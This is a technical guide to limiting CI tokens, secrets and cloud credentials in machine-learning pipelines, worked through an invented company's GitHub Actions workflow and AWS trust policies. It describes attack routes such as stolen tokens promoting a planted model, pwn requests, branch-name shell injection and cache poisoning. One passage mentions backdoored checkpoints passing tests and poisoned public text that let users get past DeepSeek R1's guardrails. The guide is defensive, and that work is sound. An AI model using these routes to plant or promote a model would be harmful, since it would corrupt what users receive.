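# Limiting CI tokens and write access to model registries and deployment pipelines in machine-learning organisations

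## How a model travels from code to users

A continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline automatically builds, tests and deploys software in response to events in a code repository. Organisations that develop machine-learning models use these pipelines to fetch data, train a model, test it, file it in a catalogue and release it to users, often without a person handling the files. To do this, a pipeline must hold credentials, which are keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes pipelines that hold credentials to package registries, model registries and production clusters at the same time. Someone who obtains those credentials can change the model that users receive without breaking into the machines that run it.

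The usual remedy is least privilege, a rule Saltzer and Schroeder named in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. A program that holds permissions its task does not use is over-privileged. In a pipeline, a job that only tests a model should not be able to publish one. Applying the rule takes some knowledge of which permissions each job needs.

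### One model, five stages

Larkfield, an invented company, sells a customer-support assistant that runs on an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. Larkfield retrains the model every few weeks on recent support conversations. It keeps its training code on GitHub and runs its pipeline on GitHub Actions, a service launched in 2019. *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo, 2022) reports that the hundred most-starred repositories on GitHub all used the service by July 2022. GitLab and Bitbucket offer similar services.

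A model's path to users starts when an engineer merges a code change, such as a new learning rate. The merge is an event that starts a workflow, which GitHub defines as a configurable automated process that runs one or more jobs. A pull request, a schedule or a person clicking a button can also start one. Each job runs a list of steps in order on a machine called a runner. A step is either a short script or an action, a reusable component that often comes from a third party. The workflow is a text file in the same repository as the code, so people who can change the code can usually also change what the pipeline does.

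GitHub gives every job its own GITHUB_TOKEN, a temporary credential that works only on the one repository. The job can use it to download the code and, if Larkfield's settings allow, change it. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that a thief holding a token with write permission could alter repository contents and published releases. At Larkfield the obvious target would be the training script. A push made with this token does not start a new workflow run, so the altered script would not run until an engineer's next change started the pipeline.

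In the second stage, a job fine-tunes the model, which means it continues training an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The job reads the base model and the support conversations from cloud storage and writes back a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights together with the files needed to run them, such as the tokenizer that turns text into numbers. GITHUB_TOKEN does not give access to cloud storage, so Larkfield has put a storage key in the repository's settings as a secret, a stored credential that a workflow can read. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file names it. Anyone with write access to the repository can add that name, so GitHub warns that write access to a repository brings read access to all the secrets configured in it.

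Larkfield's storage key permits reading the data and the base model and writing to the checkpoint folder, so anyone who stole it could overwrite a finished checkpoint. If the key also permitted writing to the data folder, which training never requires, the thief could alter the conversations, and Larkfield's own job would train the model on them. A malicious package could also steal the key, because every package the training job installs runs in the same environment as the key. Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that make up a typical AI system and found 11,508 packages, though no single job installs all of them.

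A second job then evaluates the checkpoint. It loads the weights, puts a fixed set of test questions to the model and writes a score report. This job has its own storage key, which permits reading checkpoints and writing to the results folder and nothing else. Someone with that key could forge a passing score for a bad checkpoint, but could not touch the checkpoint. The job also computes the checkpoint's digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies exact file contents: change one byte and the digest changes. Later jobs can compare digests to confirm that they are handling the file that passed. That works only if the person who can swap the file cannot also rewrite the recorded digest. (A genuine pass has limits of its own, because a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only a particular input activates, need not affect the answers to ordinary test questions.)

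The fourth stage is registration. A model registry is a catalogue that stores model versions and records which one is approved or in use. Larkfield uses the registry in MLflow, an open-source toolkit for managing models. The registry gives each new checkpoint under the same name the next version number, links it to the run that produced it, and allows optional tags, such as one recording that validation is complete. Larkfield's third job registers the new checkpoint as version 42 of the support assistant, using a registry token that permits reading old versions and creating new ones. A thief could use that token to register a checkpoint made elsewhere. Tags would offer little protection, since they are just text and anyone with permission to write them can write "approved". The planted model would not reach customers yet, because the serving system loads only the version that Larkfield has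 promoted.

Promotion, the fifth stage, means marking a registered version as the one to deploy. MLflow does this with an alias, a movable name that points to a version. Larkfield's serving system loads whichever version has the alias "champion", so when the fourth job moves the alias from version 41 to version 42, customers get the new model. The job edits only a few bytes in the registry, without copying weights or changing code, so the token that permits the edit is the most dangerous credential in the pipeline. A thief could use it to deploy any registered version to customers, including one that Larkfield had withdrawn for bad behaviour.

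Larkfield therefore keeps this last token in an environment, a named deployment target (here "production") with its own secrets and approval rules. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a job cannot read the secrets of an environment that requires approval until a reviewer approves the job. The serving system has a separate, read-only credential for fetching the weights. However, Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a serving system's routing rules can send traffic to a different version without any change to the model files, so anyone who can edit those rules can in effect promote a model.

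This assumes that Larkfield sets up its keys carefully. In a hurry, it would create a single key that opens both storage and the registry, and reference it in every job. The jobs would still run, but a rogue package in the training job could promote a model, so the stages would not be separated in practice. Even with separate keys, jobs in one workflow can interfere with each other, for instance when an early job writes files that a later job processes. GitHub says that one compromised action can expose every secret configured on the repository, and advises replacing stored cloud keys with short-lived, narrowly scoped ones.

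### Theft and alteration

An intruder in Larkfield's pipeline might copy the weights, which is a breach of confidentiality, or change them, which is a breach of integrity. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the two and noted that an intruder can modify information without seeing it. The two attacks also need different credentials. An intruder with the serving system's read-only credential could steal the model but not alter it. Planting a model would require only a token that can add versions to the registry, and such a token couldn't be used to steal one.

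What follows concerns the alteration of models, although theft has had more attention. RAND, an American research institute, devoted its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* to theft, reasoning that the weights embody everything a developer has invested in data, algorithms and computing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, find no equivalent framework for integrity, which they define as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour.

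Banerjee and Aarne divide alterations to a model into sabotage and subversion, according to their purpose. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, and they expect capability benchmarks and performance monitoring to catch most of it. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker, such as a coding model that writes insecure code when it meets a certain phrase. They think poisoned training data is the most likely route for either, and give other routes a lower priority. Their example is a researcher called Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Pliny didn't steal a credential, so restricting DeepSeek's pipeline tokens would not have helped. Access limits protect against the narrower danger of somebody changing the data, training script, checkpoint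 or registry from inside. Banerjee and Aarne include access controls and tamper-proof logs among the defences against that.

### How model pipelines differ from software pipelines

Most advice on securing pipelines comes from ordinary software and applies imperfectly to models. One reason is the distinction Cesarano and Monperrus draw between symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, and trained artifacts, whose behaviour no one can infer by inspecting them. If a thief edits Larkfield's training script, a colleague may notice the changed line, but if the thief edits the checkpoint, the colleague has 8 billion numbers to look at. Software relies heavily on code review for protection. Weights have no equivalent, so their security depends more on controlling who may write the file.

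Nobody can check a model by rebuilding it, either. With careful engineering, two parties who compile the same source code can obtain identical files, and a mismatch between the digests then reveals tampering. Training doesn't repeat exactly, because graphics processors (GPUs) schedule their work in varying order, the order of additions affects rounding, and the small differences compound over millions of training steps. Two untampered runs of Larkfield's training job would produce different checkpoints with different digests. A digest can therefore establish that the registry holds the same file that the evaluation job tested, but not how that file was made. An attacker who controls the training job would obtain a valid record for a poisoned checkpoint. Cesarano and Monperrus propose using digests to verify the steps that do repeat exactly, such as data preparation and format conversion,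 and keeping special assurances for the training step alone.

At two bytes per parameter, Larkfield's weights occupy 16 gigabytes, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model would occupy 140. Organisations normally keep files this large in cloud storage, which has its own permissions and is not covered by the code repository's review rules. Operators often compress a model before serving it by storing its numbers at lower precision, a step called quantisation. The compressed file keeps the model's name but has different contents and hence a different digest. If Larkfield serves the compressed version without evaluating it, its customers use an untested file.

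Hardware causes the most practical trouble. The only GPU machine listed in GitHub's *Machine sizes for larger runners* has a single Tesla T4 card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which Larkfield's weights would fill before training began. The company therefore connects its own GPU servers as self-hosted runners. A GitHub-hosted runner is a fresh virtual machine that is removed after the job, but a self-hosted runner carries no such guarantee, so untrusted code from one job can stay on the machine and capture the next job's credentials. Approval rules also help less, because GitHub does not isolate jobs on self-hosted runners even when they use an environment. GITHUB_TOKEN lasts at most 24 hours on these machines, so for longer jobs GitHub tells users to use a personal access token or another credential.

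GitHub advises that public repositories should almost never use self-hosted runners, but the software news site DevClass reported that PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning frameworks, used them on its repository. Some teams have the runner send training jobs to a separate cluster, which keeps the GPUs out of the pipeline, but the runner still needs a credential for the cluster.

### Kinds of evidence

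Several very different kinds of evidence bear on how well these limits work. Platform documentation describes what a given permission allows, but does not show how many organisations set it properly. Studies of real workflows measure that, though nearly all of them cover public repositories because outsiders cannot inspect private ones. Incident reports show which routes attackers used and what they reached, as far as the victims found out and chose to publish. To learn whether a poisoned checkpoint can pass ordinary tests, researchers poison a model on purpose and then evaluate it. Mathematical proofs can show that certain kinds of detection are impossible under stated assumptions, while trials of detectors show how often a particular method works on particular models. Tests of model signing measure whether a check rejects a substituted file and how long the check takes on a large file.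 There is little evidence about the pipelines inside the leading AI companies beyond what the companies report and what a few outside reviewers have been allowed to examine.

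## Limiting GITHUB_TOKEN: what GitHub's rules allow

Each job's GITHUB_TOKEN expires when the job finishes, which on a GitHub-hosted runner is after six hours at most. This short life helps when a token later turns up in a log or a downloaded file. It protects much less against a malicious package inside the job, which can use the token within seconds.

A push made with the token doesn't start a workflow, but the token can be used to start one by sending a `workflow_dispatch` or `repository_dispatch` event. If Larkfield's retraining workflow accepted either event, a thief whose stolen token had the right permissions could alter the training script and start training without waiting for an engineer's next change. The harm a stolen token can do therefore depends mostly on its permissions.

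### How GitHub works out a token's permissions

GitHub divides permissions into scopes, such as `contents` for the code and `packages` for published packages. Each scope stands at none, read or write, and write includes read. GitHub fixes the values for each job in four steps:

1. It starts from a default that the enterprise, the organisation or the repository has chosen. If any of those levels has chosen the restricted default, the repository gets the restricted default.
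2. If the workflow file has a `permissions` block at the top, that block replaces the default.
3. If the job has a block of its own, that block replaces the workflow's.
4. If the run comes from a pull request opened from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under somebody else's control, GitHub lowers every write permission to read.

According to the table in *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, the permissive default gives write access to nearly every scope, while the restricted default lets a job read the code, packages and some basic metadata. An administrator can override the limit on forks by choosing to send write tokens to workflows that start from them, according to GitHub's *Automatic token authentication*. The limit does not apply to the `pull_request_target` event, discussed below.

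Once a `permissions` block names any scope, GitHub sets every scope it leaves out to none, except `metadata`, which always stays readable. A block containing only `contents: read` therefore lets a job fetch the code and do almost nothing else. An engineer who adds only `id-token: write` to a job unintentionally stops it from downloading a private repository, because `contents` drops to none. An empty block, `permissions: {}`, grants nothing.

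GitHub recommends a read-only default for GITHUB_TOKEN because the workflow file can grant individual jobs more permissions. Anyone who can change that file can change the permissions, so it is worth guarding. A CODEOWNERS file, which names the people who must approve changes to particular folders, can cover the folder that holds the workflows.

*Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) recounts that early workflows all received a token that could write to almost everything in the repository. GitHub added the `permissions` key in 2021 but kept the permissive default. In February 2023 it made the default read-only for new enterprises, new organisations outside an enterprise and new repositories in personal accounts (GitHub, 2023). A new repository inside an organisation inherits the organisation's setting. If Larkfield opened its GitHub organisation in 2021 and never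 changed the setting, any new repository it creates will still give every job a write token by default.

### The scopes that matter to a model pipeline

Most scopes cover issues, discussions and other things that have little to do with the model. Six can affect what Larkfield's customers receive, or what its staff believe about it.

| Scope | What write access permits | Possible harm at Larkfield |
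|---|---|---|
| `contents` | Pushing commits and tags, creating and editing releases | A thief alters the training script or the evaluation questions |
| `packages` | Publishing packages and container images | A thief replaces the container image that serves the model |
| `deployments` | Creating deployment records and setting their status | A false "success" misleads staff and any tool that acts on the record |
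| `actions` | Starting, cancelling and re-running workflows | A thief re-runs an old promotion job to bring back an earlier model |
| `attestations` | Storing provenance attestations, the signed records of which pipeline produced a file | Together with `id-token`, a thief gives a poisoned checkpoint a valid record of origin |
| `id-token` | Requesting a workflow identity token, which cloud providers exchange for temporary credentials | A thief gains whatever cloud access the provider grants that workflow |

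The name `id-token: write` is misleading because the scope doesn't let a job change anything on GitHub. Tenki, a cloud company, lists no read level for it. The scope is set to none even under the permissive default, so a job has to request it explicitly.

Larkfield should also watch the `pull-requests` permission. Houwing points out that workflows could once approve pull requests, and that their approval counted where a rule required one. Someone who stole a job's token could have used it to approve a change to the training script. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to block these approvals, but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

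### Why steps cannot have separate permissions

GitHub grants permissions to a workflow or a job, not to individual steps. All steps in a job run on the same machine and share the same GITHUB_TOKEN. A training job typically downloads the code, installs packages, runs a script and uploads a result. If the upload needs write access, the package installer gets it too.

An engineer might try to get round this by creating a second, weaker token and passing it to the step that runs third-party code. The job's own token stays within reach, though. GitHub warns that an action can read GITHUB_TOKEN from the job's context even when the workflow never passes it in. The token may also be lying on the disk. According to *Audit Rules*, the documentation of a workflow scanner called zizmor, the standard checkout action by default saves a credential in the downloaded repository's git settings so that later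 git commands can use it. Setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents that, but does not remove the token from the context. (Granite, a research system, enforces limits step by step from outside GitHub's own rules.)

The reliable fix is to move the step that needs write access into a separate job and keep third-party code out of that job. GitHub does this in Agentic Workflows, its service for running AI agents inside Actions. The agent runs in a job with read-only permissions, and another job opens the issues or posts the comments it requests. GitHub says the drawback is one extra job.

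Using separate jobs adds somewhat more overhead in a model pipeline. Each job starts on its own runner, so it has to download the code and install its packages again, and files from earlier jobs do not carry over. If training and evaluation share a job, the evaluation script can read the 16-gigabyte checkpoint from the local disk. A separate evaluation job has to fetch it from storage, which takes about two minutes over a one-gigabit connection. That delay hardly matters next to a training run of many hours. Someone also has to maintain a longer workflow file and remember why each permission is there. Microsoft's *Workflow Permissions* has a table that gives the reason for each write permission in one of the company's projects. One job, for example, has `contents: write` because it edits the text of a release.

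### Larkfield's workflow, before and after

Here is the file Larkfield might write in a hurry. It works, and every line of it runs with full access.

```yaml
name: Retrain
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions: write-all
jobs:
  retrain:
    runs-on: [self-hosted, gpu]
    env:
      ML_KEY: ${{ secrets.ML_KEY }}   # opens storage and registry
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: pip install -r requirements.txt
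      - run: python train.py
      - run: python evaluate.py
      - run: python register.py
      - run: python promote.py
      - run: gh release create "model-$GITHUB_RUN_NUMBER" --notes-file scores.md
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
```

Only the last command, which publishes a release note on GitHub, needs to write to the repository. But the workflow grants `write-all` instead of listing specific permissions, so any package in `requirements.txt` can rewrite the training script. The same package can also read a key used to promote models.

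The rewritten version starts from nothing and adds permissions job by job. `FULL_COMMIT_SHA` stands for the 40-character identifier of an exact commit.

```yaml
name: Retrain
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  train:
    runs-on: [self-hosted, gpu-train]
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_SHA  # v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
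      - run: pip install --require-hashes -r train.txt
      - run: python train.py
        env:
          STORAGE_KEY: ${{ secrets.TRAIN_STORAGE_KEY }}

  evaluate:
    needs: train
    runs-on: [self-hosted, gpu-eval]
    permissions:
      contents: read
    outputs:
      digest: ${{ steps.score.outputs.digest }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_SHA  # v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
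      - run: pip install --require-hashes -r evaluate.txt
      - id: score
        run: python evaluate.py
        env:
          STORAGE_KEY: ${{ secrets.EVAL_STORAGE_KEY }}

  register:
    needs: evaluate
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    outputs:
      version: ${{ steps.add.outputs.version }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_SHA  # v7
        with:
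          persist-credentials: false
      - run: pip install --require-hashes -r registry.txt
      - id: add
        run: python register.py
        env:
          DIGEST: ${{ needs.evaluate.outputs.digest }}
          REGISTRY_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.REGISTER_TOKEN }}

  promote:
    needs: register
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
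      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_SHA  # v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: pip install --require-hashes -r registry.txt
      - run: python promote.py
        env:
          VERSION: ${{ needs.register.outputs.version }}
          REGISTRY_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.PROMOTE_TOKEN }}

  release-note:
    needs: [register, promote]
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
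      contents: write
    steps:
      - run: gh release create "model-$VERSION" --repo "$GITHUB_REPOSITORY" --notes "Promoted"
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          VERSION: ${{ needs.register.outputs.version }}
```

The `on` lines are unchanged, so only a push to the main branch starts the workflow and a stranger's pull request cannot. The top-level `permissions: {}` covers any job added later without its own permissions. That job will fail until its author requests the permissions it needs.

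Four jobs have `contents: read` because they have to download their scripts from a private repository. They never push anything, so they set `persist-credentials: false`. The `--require-hashes` option makes the installer reject any package whose digest differs from the recorded one. Registration and promotion share a short package list, so neither installs the dozens of packages that training needs.

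The `needs` lines keep the jobs in order and stop the sequence if one fails. The evaluation job passes the digest of the checkpoint it tested to the registration job, which stores it with the new version. Each job references only its own key, and the promotion token is stored in the `production` environment, where it is unavailable until a reviewer approves. Attaching a key to a single step is tidy but offers little protection, because the other steps share the machine. Registration and promotion run on GitHub-hosted machines because neither needs a GPU and both benefit from starting on a clean machine.

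That leaves only the release-note job with `contents: write`. This job downloads no code, installs nothing, and runs a single command using a tool that GitHub preinstalls on its runners, so a rogue package can't run there. A rogue package in the training job can still read the repository and misuse the training storage key, but it can no longer alter the code, and it never runs in a job that has a registry token.

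### Pull requests from strangers

Suppose Larkfield now makes the repository public and invites contributions. A well-scoped token in the retraining workflow does not protect the company from mistakes in its other workflows, and the `pull_request_target` event has led to many such mistakes.

The `pull_request` event runs the workflow file from the proposed change. A stranger may have written that file, so GitHub supplies a read-only token and withholds the secrets. These limits prevented maintainers from automatically labelling or commenting on outside pull requests, so GitHub added `pull_request_target` in 2020. It runs the workflow file from the repository's default branch, with access to secrets and a token that can write. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe as long as only the repository's own code runs.

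The trouble comes when an engineer wants to test the contributor's code using a secret, for instance to fetch a private package. The workflow downloads the contributor's version and runs its tests, which gives a stranger's code access to the company's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". A `permissions` block still limits the token here, but it doesn't protect the secrets. Fiedler and Larson (2026), who both work on security at the Python Software Foundation, discuss the problem in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*. They don't think the maintainers caught by it were careless, since the unsafe workflow differs from the safe one by one line.

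The best control is to use `pull_request` and do without the secret. If a job needs both the stranger's code and the secret, Larkfield can split it into two workflows, one that runs the code without secrets and one that has secrets and reads the results. The second workflow must treat those results as untrusted data and never execute them.

GitHub has also changed its checkout action. Version 7, released in June 2026, refuses to download a fork's code under `pull_request_target` unless the workflow's author explicitly opts out. The newsletter Main Branch gives 20 July as the date for extending this change to older supported versions. The change prevents the most common form of the mistake but leaves several others possible. Among these, GitHub (2026) lists workflows that fetch the code with git commands, workflows that download an unrelated third-party repository, and workflows started by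 other events, such as `issue_comment`, which fires when anyone comments on an issue or pull request.

A second change from June lets administrators forbid risky events. Before then, GitHub ran whatever workflow file came with the commit, so an attacker with access to the repository could rewrite the file and run it (GitHub, 2026). Under the new workflow execution policies, GitHub checks a set of rules before a run begins. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) describes event rules, which list the events that may start a workflow, and actor rules, which list the people, roles and apps that may start one. Since the feature left preview on 17 September, administrators have been able to apply a rule to a single workflow file. Larkfield could let every engineer write code and run tests but allow only its platform team to start retraining.

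Fiedler and Larson advise setting up a policy and checking what it would block before enforcing it. Organisations on a paid plan can cover all their repositories with one policy, while those on the free plan must set a policy for each repository. Smith adds that GitHub lists evaluate mode, which shows what a rule would block without blocking it, as an Enterprise Cloud feature. Replacing old workflows also takes time. In November 2026 the foundation had a policy in place for the organisation behind PyPI, Python's package index, but was still moving a few repositories in the main Python organisation off the risky events.

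GitHub set its own rule for public repositories. Its *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that the `pull_request_target` event would stop working in every public repository without a policy that allows it. GitHub moved the start date from 2 November to 2 December and held two two-hour trial blocks between those dates. A maintainer should check the repository's policy page to confirm that the rule is enforced, because in evaluate mode the runs continue with only a warning. The rule doesn't cover private repositories, so Larkfield would have had to write its own before it went public.

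An approval rule on the production environment is still useful. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), an environment's branch rules now apply to the branch whose workflow is running, which for `pull_request_target` is the default branch. An environment open only to the main branch therefore allows these runs, and the human reviewer is the remaining barrier.

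### Text that turns into commands

A contributor can also attack a workflow that never downloads the contributed code. Workflows often use the title of a pull request, the name of a branch or the text of a comment. If the workflow's author places that text directly inside a shell script, GitHub inserts it before the shell starts, so the shell treats it as part of the script and runs any commands it contains. Houwing reports that attackers got into the build of the Ultralytics computer vision library in December 2024 using only a malicious branch name.

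The control is to put the text in an environment variable first, so that the shell receives it as a value:

```yaml
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
  run: ./label.sh "$TITLE"
```

The rewritten retraining workflow handles the digest and the version number in the same way, although both come from Larkfield's own jobs. Otherwise, a malicious package in the evaluation job could write a command in place of the digest, and the registration job would run it. GitHub's CodeQL scanner can find this unsafe pattern in workflow files and is free for public repositories.

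### The shared cache

GitHub offers a cache where one run can store files for later runs to restore, which saves time reinstalling the same packages. Jobs with very different permissions can share it. Houwing recounts that in 2024 the security researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated an attack from a workflow with no secrets and a read-only token. The workflow planted files in the cache, and a release workflow then restored and used them. Limiting GITHUB_TOKEN did not help, because writing to the cache does not depend on the token's permissions.

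Since June 2026, runs that outsiders can start have been able to restore files from the default branch's cache but not add to it. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) lists the events that can still write there, including `push`, `schedule` and `workflow_dispatch`. Ordinary `pull_request` runs keep their own writable cache. A workflow that loses write access logs a warning and continues without saving, so a team may notice only that its builds are slower. A workflow's author can declare write access again, but this brings back the risk.

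The change stops outsiders from writing to the cache, but a malicious package still could. Larkfield's training job starts from a push, so it can write to the default branch's cache. If a package in that job put an altered library there and the promotion job restored it, the package's code would run in the same job as the promotion token. The rewritten workflow therefore uses no cache. Scientific Python, a community that publishes guides for research software, also advises against caching in release jobs. Larkfield could reasonably add a cache to the training job, where it would save the most time, as long as registration and promotion never restore from it.

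### Actions whose code can change

The hurried workflow called `actions/checkout@v7`. `v7` is a tag, and the action's owner, or anyone who steals the owner's credentials, can point it to different code at any time. The Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* describes how an attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a popular security scanning action in March 2026. The malicious code ran first and the scan then ran as usual, so the affected workflows looked normal.

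Pinning the action to a full commit SHA, a hash that identifies one exact commit, prevents this. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to enforce pinning with a policy that fails any workflow with an unpinned action (GitHub, 2025). The engineer still has to check where the commit came from, because a commit in somebody's fork can appear to belong to the original action. A SHA copied from a stranger's suggestion may therefore pin Larkfield to the stranger's code.

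Pinning an action to a SHA also prevents it from receiving security fixes automatically. Workflows that used a movable tag such as `v4` received the safer checkout automatically, but Socket, a security company, pointed out that owners of workflows pinned to a SHA would have to upgrade. GitHub's alerts about vulnerable actions do not cover actions pinned to a SHA either. A team that pins therefore needs a routine for updates, such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes new versions as pull requests. Since July 2026 Dependabot has by default waited until a release is at least three days old, to give others time to notice a malicious one, but it does not delay security fixes.

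A pin also covers only the action that the workflow names. Many actions call other actions, often by tag, and the workflow's author may never see them. Lockfiles, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on 28 October 2026, cover these nested actions too. A command-line tool records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, directly or through other actions, in a file named `actions.lock`, and GitHub runs those commits even if a tag moves. The workflow can keep its readable tags, Dependabot updates the lockfile along with the action, and administrators can require lockfiles by policy. GitHub cautions that a lockfile doesn't show whether an action is safe, so somebody should read the code before locking it.

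For Larkfield, the lockfile would replace the long SHAs in the example above. It would not cover the Python packages, which far outnumber the actions and rely on the digests in the package lists.

### Runners that serve more than one job

Larkfield trains and evaluates on its own GPU servers, where leftover code from one job can capture the next job's token. GitHub considers wiping the runner after every job less effective than it seems, because a self-hosted runner isn't guaranteed to take only one job before the wipe. If two jobs overlap, one can read a secret that the other passed on its command line.

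GitHub offers just-in-time runners, each of which accepts at most one job before GitHub removes it from the repository. The limit applies to the runner software, not the server it runs on. A company that rents virtual machines can delete the whole machine after a job, but one that owns its GPUs will reuse the same hardware within minutes, so it must start every job from a clean disk image. Larkfield also runs training and evaluation on separate machines, labelled `gpu-train` and `gpu-eval`, because training installs the most outside code and a compromise there should not reach the job that decides whether a checkpoint passes.

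Runner groups restrict which repositories can use a machine. Without them, a machine registered for the whole organisation may accept jobs from any repository in it, including a forgotten experiment with a carelessly written workflow. GitHub also advises keeping private keys off these machines and limiting their access to sensitive internal services.

### Secrets and network access

Under all these controls, a workflow can still read any repository secret it names, and code on a runner can still send what it reads anywhere on the internet. In March 2026 GitHub (2026) published a roadmap that would change both. Scoped secrets would tie a secret to a particular branch, environment or workflow, so a new or altered workflow file would not receive it. A firewall for GitHub-hosted runners would block connections to destinations the organisation has not approved, even if an attacker took full control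 of the runner. GitHub also promised the Actions Data Stream, a near real-time record of workflow runs that a company could send to its own storage.

GitHub aimed to preview scoped secrets and the Data Stream within three to six months, and the firewall within six to nine. On 28 July, GitHub described the firewall as a technical preview that logs outgoing traffic but does not yet block it. GitHub did not mention scoped secrets or the Data Stream in its account of the year's changes. The firewall would not cover Larkfield's GPU servers in any case, so Larkfield would still need its own network rules for the training job, which handles the customer conversations and the most outside code.

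Larkfield should therefore assume the older rule applies, under which an engineer with write access can add a workflow that references any repository secret. The promotion token is protected because it sits in an environment with a reviewer. The two storage keys and the registration token lack that protection and keep working long after a job ends, so they are the weakest part of the rewritten file.

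## Limiting cloud credentials: what the providers' rules allow

Larkfield stores its data and checkpoints on Amazon Web Services (AWS), so the two storage keys in its workflow are AWS access keys. These keys work from any computer until somebody deletes them, so a copy that an engineer pasted into a notebook two years ago still opens the same folders.

A workflow identity token removes the need for a stored cloud key. The token is a short statement, signed by GitHub, that identifies the running job by details such as its repository, branch and environment. AWS checks the token and gives the job credentials that expire after an hour by default. The method follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. With this method, Larkfield has no cloud key in its repository settings that a thief could copy, but it has to specify in AWS exactly which jobs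 may receive credentials.

### The exchange

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token and names the audience, meaning the service that will receive it. Only a job with `id-token: write` can do this.
2. GitHub writes a token describing that job, signs it and returns it.
3. The job sends the token to AWS and names the cloud role it wants. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, this call needs no AWS credentials.
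4. AWS verifies the signature, the issuer and the expiry time, then compares the audience, the subject and any other required details with the role's trust policy, the list of conditions for taking on the role.
5. If everything matches, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role.

Here are the important parts of a token from Larkfield's promotion job. Each line is a claim.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
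  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:larkfield@123456/assistant@456789:environment:production",
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "environment": "production",
  "job_workflow_ref": "larkfield/model-pipelines/.github/workflows/promote.yml@refs/heads/main",
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1796429100
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is GitHub, and the audience (`aud`) is the AWS service that hands out temporary credentials. The last two lines give the times of issue and expiry in seconds. They are five minutes apart, as in GitHub's sample token, so a token found in an old log has expired and is useless.

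The subject (`sub`) needs more care. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* says that the default subject contains the repository and, if the job uses an environment, the environment's name. Without an environment, the subject contains the repository and either `pull_request`, if a pull request started the run, or the branch or tag. The promotion job uses an environment, so its subject does not include the main branch. The numbers after the @ signs are permanent IDs for the organisation and the repository.

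`job_workflow_ref` identifies a reusable workflow, a file that other workflows can call to run a job. Larkfield has moved its promotion job into one and keeps it in a repository that only the platform team can change. The trust policy for the promotion role accepts one repository, one environment and that one file:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
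    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:larkfield@123456/assistant@456789:environment:production",
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:job_workflow_ref": "larkfield/model-pipelines/.github/workflows/promote.yml@refs/heads/main",
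        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

All three conditions must hold. If an engineer wrote a new workflow in the assistant repository and pointed it at the production environment, its token would have the right subject but the wrong `job_workflow_ref`, and AWS would reject it. The engineer can still call the approved workflow with a bad version number, so that workflow has to validate its inputs.

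AWS (2026) announced on 2 February that trust policies could check claims specific to GitHub, such as `job_workflow_ref`. Until then they could check only a few standard claims, mainly the audience and the subject. Akaike (2026), in *[Update] AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation*, explains that the default subject could not express a rule such as "this branch and this environment", so many teams used wildcards. Administrators could, and still can, solve this by changing the subject's format on GitHub to include more claims. GitHub still says in its AWS guide that AWS does not support custom claims, but this is out of date.

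The new conditions vary in strength. `workflow` contains only the workflow's name, which anyone can copy into another file. `repository_id` is better than `repository` because the ID stays the same when the repository is renamed.

### What a role may do once a job has it

The trust policy decides who can take on a role. Separate policies decide what the role can do, and AWS combines them as follows:

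**effective access = (role policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy) − explicit denies**

The role policy lists the role's permissions. An administrator can limit them with a permissions boundary, and the job can request a further limit, called a session policy, during the exchange. AWS ignores either limit if nobody has set it, and refuses anything that no policy allows. An explicit deny overrides every permission (AWS, *Policy evaluation logic*). Organisation-wide limits can narrow the permissions further.

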